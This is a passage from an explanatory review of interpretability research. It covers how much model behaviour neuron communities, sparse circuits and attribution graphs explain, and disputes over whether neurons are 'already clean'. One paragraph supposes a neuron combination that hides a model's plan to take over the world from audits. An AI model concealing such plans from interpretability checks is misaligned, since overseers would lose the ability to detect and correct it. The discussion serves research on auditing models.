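| All six | 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| All six | 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| All six | 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

The 10.3% includes everything counted in the other rows. It is higher than 5.7% because different resolutions find communities that explain different prompts. It is lower than the sum of the six resolutions' figures because their prompts overlap, as in the example with two detectors. Allowing at most 16 neurons reduces it to 6.7%, and also requiring one community to explain at least eight layers reduces it to 2.5%.

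Trying more resolutions would add little, since the 14 that the researchers tested cover 10.4% combined. They picked the best six using the same prompts they measured coverage on, which could have inflated the result. But when they repeated the choice on the training prompts, they got the same six.

The 10.3% includes any prompt for which a community explains the MLP contribution of a single layer while the attention heads and all the other layers work normally, so it is not the share of predictions that communities fully explain. The published shares imply that the community explaining the most layers on each prompt covers an average of 0.6 to 1.6 of the model's 32 layers, so coverage is only about 2% to 5% when counted by layer as well as by prompt.

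For a baseline, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved the size of every community and how often each neuron appeared. In a separate run with one million prompts, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones covered 2.9%, so about 7 percentage points are due to how the search grouped the neurons. Subtracting the whole baseline may be slightly too strict, because a shuffled community can pass when it happens to contain one very influential neuron. The baseline applies only to the one-layer criterion, so it can't be subtracted from the 3.3% for 12 layers.

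The same run compared ways of choosing the neurons to group. When the researchers ranked neurons by how strongly they activated, without using gradients, coverage was 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly below the shuffled baseline. This suggests that a search based only on responses can miss most of the groups that a search based on estimated effects would find. It doesn't test a purity filter directly, because strong activation isn't the same as purity.

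### Which behaviours the covered prompts involve

Coverage is concentrated in a few communities. At the best single resolution, ten communities cover about 1.5% of all prompts, which is more than a quarter of that resolution's total coverage.

Shilov and colleagues used a language model to sort 5,281 communities from this resolution into classes of behaviour. These are some of the results:

| Class | Share of communities | Share of covered prompts |
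|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing particular words | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |

By prompt count, grammar has five times the share of topic vocabulary, but counting communities would suggest that topic vocabulary matters three times as much as grammar. The researchers say the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

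Prompts that involve retrieval or computation, such as arithmetic, factual recall and copying from context, make up 2.9% of the covered prompts and less than 0.2% of all prompts. Researchers often choose these behaviours for circuit studies. Most of the measured coverage comes from simpler operations, such as completing the phrase "each other".

Despite the low total, the other 90% of prompts may still have a compact mechanism. The method examines only the last position in the prompt, so it misses neurons that act on earlier words. It also puts each neuron in only one community per resolution, which can separate neurons that belong together. The researchers say their result is not an upper limit.

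### Sixteen predictions in a sparse model

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports much higher figures for a small model built to be interpretable. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. For each token, each layer keeps the activations of its eight most active neurons out of 8,192 and sets the rest to zero.

They took 16 prompts, including "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model completes with "eat". They built a separate circuit for each prompt by adding neurons until the circuit reproduced the prediction, then measured two ratios:

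F = probability of the target with only the circuit's neurons / probability in the full model

C = probability of the target without the circuit's neurons / probability in the full model

A good circuit has F near 1 and C near 0. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits had an F of at least 0.95, but only 11 had a C of 0.2 or less. Ten passed both tests. The failures differ in kind:

| Target word | Neurons needed for F ≥ 0.95 | C at that size | C with 20 neurons |
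|---|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| eat | 11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| door | 49 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

Three neurons are almost enough to predict "mirror", but removing them leaves the word with 91% of its original probability. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways. The 20-neuron circuit for "door" is simply too small, since a 49-neuron circuit passes both tests.

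As a control, removing 11 random neurons from the model hardly changed the probability of "eat". This is a weak control because each token activates only about one neuron in 1,000. A random set of 11 will usually contain none that are active anywhere in the prompt, so removing it changes nothing. Random neurons drawn from those active on the prompt would be a fairer control.

Ten out of 16 is 63%, but this isn't comparable with the 10.3% for Llama. Korznikov and colleagues built each circuit for one prompt and tested it on the same prompt, whereas the Llama figure comes from testing existing neuron communities on new prompts. The 16 prompts were also easy, because the model gave the target word a probability of at least 80% on each. The results show that compact circuits exist for many confident predictions in this model, but they don't show how often a circuit found on one prompt would explain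 another.

### A quarter of the prompts tried

The best-known success rate in this area is much less formal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated its MLPs with 30 million sparse features, then built attribution graphs, each tracing how the active features influence each other and the answer on a single prompt. They say these graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

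The researchers add that the rate of satisfying results is difficult to quantify precisely. They had no fixed standard for a satisfying result and used whichever prompts they happened to try. The rate on ordinary text would be lower if they mostly tried prompts that looked promising, but it could be higher if they often chose difficult prompts to test the method's limits.

Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they call the published examples a biased sample. The quarter is therefore better understood as the share of investigations that produced something useful than as the share of the model's behaviour that anyone has explained.

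A case study of rhyming poems shows why failures are hard to interpret. In about half of the poems, the researchers found features for the rhyming word that were active before the model began the line, which suggests that it plans ahead. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or it may have planned with a word for which the researchers had no feature.

### The error term

Circuits built from SAE features have an additional gap, the error term, which is the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Attribution graphs have the same gap and represent it with error nodes. Nobody can interpret an error node as a concept, so its contribution to the behaviour counts as unexplained. Neuron circuits have no error term, because neurons are part of the original model.

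SAE researchers often report reconstruction error as a share of variance, but even a small share can matter a great deal. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first varies with the topic of the text and has a standard deviation of 10, and the second encodes the answer and has a standard deviation of 1. An SAE that reconstructs only the first coordinate explains 99% of the variance but misses the answer completely.

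*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives an extreme example. It compared the predictions of attribution graphs with those of the original model on ten samples. The average KL divergence was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. If the original model were certain of a token, a divergence of 46.96 would mean that the graph without error nodes gave that token a probability of about 4 in 10²¹.

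The study correctly presents this as evidence that a faithful graph needs error nodes. But a near-perfect match is almost guaranteed when error nodes are included, because they add back exactly what the features missed on that prompt. The figure of 46.96 is more informative about coverage, because it shows that the features could not reproduce the predictions without the error nodes.

However, error terms cannot always do a task on their own. In the verb-agreement task, Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance by removing only a few nodes from the circuit, even with every SAE error left in place. Removing the errors from the residual stream also badly damaged performance, so the model seems to need both the features and the errors.

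Researchers can report this by running the circuit several times with different parts active. Here is an invented example, on the scale where the full model scores 1:

| Parts left active | Score |
|---|---|
| Features that the researcher has labelled | 0.30 |
| All features in the circuit | 0.55 |
| All features in the circuit and the error terms | 0.95 |
| Error terms only | 0.10 |

The headline score is 0.95, but the labelled features score only 0.30. Adding the error terms last raises the score by 0.40, but they score only 0.10 alone, so their contribution depends on the features. A single percentage for "the share due to error" would not show this dependence.

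Two scores measure coverage in attribution graphs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's input that comes from features or input tokens rather than error nodes, with influential nodes counting more. (This differs from the completeness of a circuit.) Replacement is the share of paths from input to output that pass only through features.

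The completeness and replacement scores can differ widely. In a chain of five steps where each node gets 80% of its input from the previous feature and 20% from an error node, completeness is 0.80. Replacement is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, because it counts only paths that avoid error nodes at every step.

Neither score requires anyone to understand the features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter version that counts only the features its procedure has sorted into named groups. This is closer to what a reader would call explained, but putting more features into groups raises the score even if the names are wrong, so the names need a separate test.

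An SAE can have a small error term without having found the right features. The sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues allows a direct check because its MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors. They trained an SAE with the correct number of features on one layer, and it reconstructed the output with an error of about 4%. But the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest SAE feature was 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709 with an error of about 1%.

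Any score that depends on an SAE should have a baseline. Shi and colleagues cite a result that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. If a circuit built from such an SAE covers nearly as much of the model's behaviour as one built from a fully trained SAE, the coverage is poor evidence that the trained SAE's features correspond to anything the model learned.

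### Precision and the choice of prompts

The simplest way to raise coverage without understanding more of the model is to loosen the criteria. In the neuron-community study, requiring only one explained layer instead of 12 raises coverage from 3.3% to 10.3%. Both figures are correct, but if only one is published, readers' impression of the communities will depend on which. Publishing coverage at several thresholds avoids this.

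Loose descriptions can also make a circuit seem to explain more than it does. Suppose a researcher says that a detector handles plural nouns, which appear in 150 of the 200 test prompts, but the detector passes the tests on only 60 of those 150. It covers 30% of all the prompts, and its precision is 40%, because the description is wrong or incomplete for the other 90 prompts with plural nouns. If the researcher doesn't report the precision, readers may assume that the detector explains plural nouns in general.

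Shilov and colleagues found that 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full "an" community passed ended in "an". They also tested the community on a separate sample of 8,000 prompts ending in "an", where the median results were well inside the thresholds for passing. They note that this kind of check is hard to repeat for thousands of communities because many other behaviours have no clear boundary.

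The mix of prompts can affect measured coverage as much as the criteria do. If a set of circuits explains 60% of easy prompts and 10% of hard ones, it covers 50% of a sample in which 80% of the prompts are easy. In ordinary text where 30% are easy, the same circuits would cover 25%. Reporting coverage separately for easy and hard prompts lets readers calculate it for another mix.

Researchers who report a coverage figure therefore need to state which texts the prompts came from, how they drew them, and which ones they excluded. They should fix this sampling rule before the search, so that prompts on which the method fails stay in the denominator. A small sample also makes the figure less precise. With 70 successes in a random sample of 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 42%. With 10 successes in 16, it would run from about 39% to 82% even if the prompts had been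 random.

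## Judging the claim that most neurons are already clean

If nearly every neuron were clean, a purity filter would seem to reject few of them, and its bias would hardly matter. The strongest case for clean neurons comes from Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 and revised two weeks later. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made a neuron that responds to both cats and cars the textbook example of an arbitrary mixture. He now thinks that he and much of the field misread such neurons, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

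### How a neuron grows offshoots

Under superposition, a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated things. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures instead come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one thing, then something related to it, then something related to that. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron responded to unrelated things.

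If the superposition hypothesis is right, the triggers that share a neuron are grouped almost by chance, and researchers have to separate them with something like an SAE before they can study the network. Cammarata's view implies that the grouping is informative and that researchers can study the neurons directly.

Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, he found neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the more arbitrary mixtures that a shortage of neurons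 should have produced.

This is good evidence that a network of that size doesn't have to mix unrelated things, but weaker evidence about the original network, whose late layers were hard to read. Cammarata also retrained the original design, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and concluded that they had spread into neighbouring concepts.

An earlier paper, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), applied SAEs to the network's early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. This seems to count against the claim, but the split alone doesn't show that a neuron's triggers were unrelated. An SAE can also split a neuron that has only one function, just as one SAE had separate features for a lowercase and a capital "L".

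### The cat-and-car neuron

*What are polysemantic neurons?*, an introductory article from AISafety.info, says the famous neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It says these do not share a subtle feature, based on a technique called feature visualization with diversity. Researchers generate several images that each activate the neuron strongly, while pushing the images to differ. If the results include distinct cats and distinct cars, the neuron appears to have separate triggers.

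Cammarata looked at the same images again and saw a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's. The revised essay says the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

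This is more than a change of wording, because "cats and cars" would not have predicted pool tables and bullet trains. The diverse images don't refute it, because pushing for diversity will produce different objects even if the neuron needs only the shape they share.

Still, someone who looks for a shared feature in a set of images will often find one. A stronger test would vary the shape and the object separately. If a plain V activates the neuron almost as strongly as a cat's face does, and a cat with a rounded outline barely activates it, the V-shape reading is right. If the rounded cat still activates the neuron and the plain V doesn't, the neuron detects cats and cars, which are usually pointed. Cat legs would also be worth testing, since they fit the V shape less obviously than faces do.

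Some of Cammarata's other examples are easier to check. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi reproduces Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Decoding the strings gave "pr" words, and so did translating the Bengali. A random string would rarely decode to such a word, so the researcher probably didn't imagine this common theme.

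Chains like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself" are harder to judge. Most pairs of concepts can be connected through a few intermediate steps, so a plausible chain in a finished neuron is weak evidence that the neuron developed that way. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way during training. A researcher could test the claim by showing a judge a neuron's early triggers and asking which of several later triggers belongs to the same neuron, with the wrong options taken from other neurons.

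### What the audits counted

The essay's best-known numbers come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. A neuron's pole is the positive or negative side of its activation. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, the 307,200-neuron model that he had studied at OpenAI in 2023.

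| Audit | Units | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | A short explanation captures over half of the variance in activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

The 1.7% is 5,203 neurons, according to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, which also gives the criterion. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each neuron, and the explanation had to predict how strongly the neuron fired. The 2026 figure depends instead on whether the neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can easily have one main meaning even if GPT-4's explanation fails to predict how strongly it fires.

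A description can correctly identify when a neuron fires and still leave much of the variance in its activations unexplained. Suppose a neuron is silent on 96 of 100 tokens and has activations of 1, 1, 1 and 9 on the other four. If a description identifies exactly those four tokens but not how strongly the neuron fires on each, the best prediction for all four is their average, 3, which explains only about 42% of the variance. Conversely, "cats or fronts of cars" might predict a neuron's activations well without giving it a single meaning.

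The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore reflects both better tools and an easier criterion, and nobody can tell from the two figures how much each contributed. Scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 method would separate the two effects. Thezvi makes a similar complaint about comparing the 1.7% with the 90%, which also come from different models.

Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the share that is clean. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, both are clean in only 81% of neurons. Even a neuron with two clean poles may have one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

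Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how the researcher treats weak activations, the depth of the layer and what the researcher counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. Not being an arbitrary mixture is a third criterion, because a neuron that responds to two related things would meet it.

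### A clean neuron can fail a purity filter

Even if all of these figures are correct, a purity filter could still reject many neurons, because the essay's definition of "clean" differs from the filter's. A filter that requires one word to fill most of a neuron's top examples would probably reject the neuron that responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself". A filter based on object classes would reject the V-shape neuron. Cammarata also says that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common he has found. One of them tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out better than the expensive alternative, which is a clear theme but has no particular trigger word.

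In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron promotes the token "John" in prompts about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, which covers only what activates it, doesn't mention John.

If Cammarata is right, filtering for a single trigger is more wasteful than it seemed, because researchers could understand many of the discarded components by looking for a broader theme or examining what those components write to the output.

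### The objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

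The disagreement is partly about words. Cammarata would count a neuron that means two or three related things as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and he argues that observers often call a neuron polysemantic because they have not yet found a good explanation for it. That is a fair warning against giving up too early, but it also makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because its defenders can always tell a critic who finds an unexplained mixture to look harder. Testing a neuron's causal effects avoids some of this dispute. If ablating the neuron for "diy" also changes how the model handles words that contain "iy", a circuit has to include both effects, however closely related they are.

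Nanda also worries that a partial account of a neuron gives no guarantee about the rest of its behaviour. Suppose a neuron does something different on one in 1,000 of its strong activations. A judge who reads 50 examples has a 95% chance of seeing none of these cases, and would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Missing them hardly affects a description of what the neuron usually does, but it is a serious problem when trying to rule out rare and dangerous behaviour.

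Neurons may also act in combination. Hindustan Times illustrates Nanda's point with a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world, but only when a neuron for socks also fires. Correct descriptions of the two neurons would not reveal the plan, and there are far too many pairs of neurons to test them all. Cammarata answers that understanding builds on itself, because each explained neuron constrains the explanations of the neurons connected to it. If a later neuron responds to the combination, researchers could find and describe that neuron. This helps less when the combination exists only as the sum of many small effects on the output.

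Other critics were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, since a researcher could describe most neurons and still not know how they work together to produce an answer.

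### Auditing a sample of neurons

The 500 GPT-2 XL neurons were a random sample, so chance variation puts the 70% at roughly 66% to 74%. Sampling error is the smallest problem with that figure. But a random sample gives every neuron equal weight, regardless of its importance. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so the remaining 2% to 4% is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Counting poles can't show whether these do little or handle something essential.

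How the neurons are judged matters more. Cammarata worked with AI tools, which sometimes made neurons look messier than they were. One tool used only the preceding text, so it reported unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. He says that closer inspection almost always explains away apparently unrelated functions in this way. But the neurons that the tool rated clean need equally close inspection, because rechecking only the messy ones corrects the errors that lower the measured share of clean neurons and leaves the errors that raise it.

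The judge may also see a single job where there are two. If t is the true share of neurons with one job, and f is the rate at which the judge mistakes a neuron with several jobs for one with a single job, then

share judged clean = t + (1 − t) × f

assuming that the judge never misses a neuron with one job. With a reported share of 90%, the true share would be 80% if f is 0.5, and only 50% if f is 0.8.

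Researchers can estimate f by making artificial mixtures. They can take ten top examples from one neuron and ten from another in the same layer, present them as a single neuron's top 20, and shuffle these lists among real ones so that the judge doesn't know which is which. Lists with every example from a different neuron would be a useful second control, because a judge who finds one job in many of those would probably find one in almost any list.

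A good description should also predict results that the judge hasn't seen. It should predict the neuron's activations on new text, including text that nearly fits the description, and the effects of ablating the neuron.

### What the technical companion tested

Goodfire published such tests on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons. The 90% figure comes from a different model, so the tests bear on the general claim rather than on that number.

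In their first test, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the selected blocks on each pass through the model. The model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. This weakens the complaint that reading top examples ignores most of what a neuron does, because the ignored part had little effect on average. But an average can hide damage to a rare ability. If the entire rise came from 1% of tokens, and those tokens had average loss before the ablation, their loss would almost quadruple.

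Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct roles the neuron plays. Most neurons had one mode, or one whose causal effect was far larger than the others'. This is a stricter test than finding a shared theme in a list of examples, because it considers what the neuron does. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also compared the neurons with a baseline of random directions, and the difference between the two is more informative than the number of modes alone.

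Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this fairly easy, so the test might not reveal that a description is too broad. If a neuron fires only on Denver sports teams but is described as firing on Colorado in general, the judge could still tell its passages from random ones. Precision is also low when a neuron rarely fires. If it fires in one passage in 100, a judge that classifies 95% of both firing and non-firing passages correctly will be right about only 16% of the passages it flags.

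Their simulation test is better evidence. The researchers had a model use the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token where the neuron fires strongly, then replaced the real activations with these predictions. Ablating the neuron raises the loss, and the predictions undid 73% of the increase that perfect predictions could have undone. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 10 units and perfect predictions could undo 8 of them, these predictions would undo about 5.8. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what the model uses from these neurons' strong activations.

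In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the group inneratom-ai checked the first of these results on 23 open models. They measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The share of neurons kept fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. The number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total.

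The 92.2% also excludes a block of neurons that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. When inneratom-ai include this block, they calculate that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, and that ranking all the neurons together would reduce this to 12%. They add that neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead. They have not run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of block depends much less on the token. Their own labelling study of the 90% claim is still to come.

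### Readable neurons in distributed circuits

A network can have neurons that are easy to interpret and still spread each computation over many of them. Shone and Dunlap found both when they studied how language models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

They also found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata on the output side, but a neuron could still contribute one concept in some prompts and an unrelated one in others without ever contributing both at once.

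A search that ablates neurons one at a time can also miss neurons that are easy to interpret. The 40 neurons that each contribute 2.5% of an effect could all have short, accurate descriptions and still fall below the search's threshold, as could the neurons that carry partial rules for arithmetic.

The same gap appears when researchers use single neurons as detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A readable neuron can help detect a class of text without covering the whole class.
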